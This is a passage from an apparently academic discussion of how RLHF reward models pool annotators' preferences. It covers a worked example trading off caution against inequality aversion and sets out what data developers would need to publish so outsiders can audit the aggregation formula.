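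A simple case illustrates how this can happen. A clinic has 12 units of care for Ann and Bob. Each unit gives Ann one unit of health. For Bob, each unit gives either 1.5 units of health or 0.5, with equal probability. The table shows how many units of care Bob should get:

| | γ_P = 0.5 | γ_P = 1 | γ_P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_M = 0 (no caution) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| γ_M = 2 (strong caution) | 5.1 | 6 | 6.4 |

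With γ_M at 2, each unit of Bob's care counts as only 0.75 units of health. This makes care for Bob look less productive, which is a reason to give him less, but it also makes him look worse off, which is a reason to give him more. The second reason outweighs the first only when inequality aversion is strong enough. The same degree of caution can therefore help or harm the person whose prospects are uncertain, and a designer with only one parameter can't set caution and inequality aversion independently.

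Abásolo and Tsuchiya object that Echazu and Nocetti's function applies risk aversion only to individuals. The function ranks C above A because C gives both people the same prospects, but it can't distinguish B from C. A public health planner might have good reason to care whether a treatment fails for everyone at once, as a flawed vaccine could. To account for this, the planner would have to combine outcomes across patients first, or mix the two orders as Gajdos and Maurin suggest.

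### What a developer would have to record

Outsiders can run the tests only if the developer keeps the scores separate until the last step. They need the full table of scores for each response, with every score labelled by person or group and by reward model, along with the weight on each. A final score of 4.5 is no use on its own, because it appears in five rows of the comparison table.

To fill in the table, the developer must record who made each comparison, using a label that stays the same across tasks. Muhumuza and colleagues also ask for information about annotators' backgrounds and for more annotators per item, so that researchers can check whether disagreements follow social groups. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person is too few for an egalitarian rule. They add that, under mild assumptions about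 the structure of preferences, two per person are enough to identify the different types of people, and a developer could then optimise any welfare function. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel, and it takes almost no effort to record.

The developer should also report any step before the final formula that changes how much weight a person gets. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score. One version of that score is the lowest of four measures of consistency, so a person who does badly on any one of them loses influence. This may reduce noise, but if Bob is inconsistent, it also makes the reward model less accurate about what he wants. A developer using the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* could publish the method's two measures of spread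 before merging them into a single "reliability filter".

The developer needs to publish the strength of each attitude in the formula, the order of the steps, and the zero point and units of the scores. Outsiders also need some direct ratings that the developer has kept out of training, from the people the system serves, because without them nobody can check for errors that all the reward models share.

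Since a pooled rule can serve either purpose, the developer must also state what the rule is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and having the authority to decide how the system should behave. When a minority of annotators has very different preferences from the majority, the designer has little reason to respond under the first role, but the other two may justify giving the minority extra weight. A low score may be a mistake to correct if the annotator is providing evidence, but is closer to a vote if the annotator has authority.

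Publishing every annotator's scores could make some annotators identifiable. A developer could instead let outsiders submit their own tables of scores, then tell them the value that the system's formula gives each option. Outsiders could then run all four tests on the formula, but they couldn't check whether the real scores are accurate or whether the trained policy follows them.
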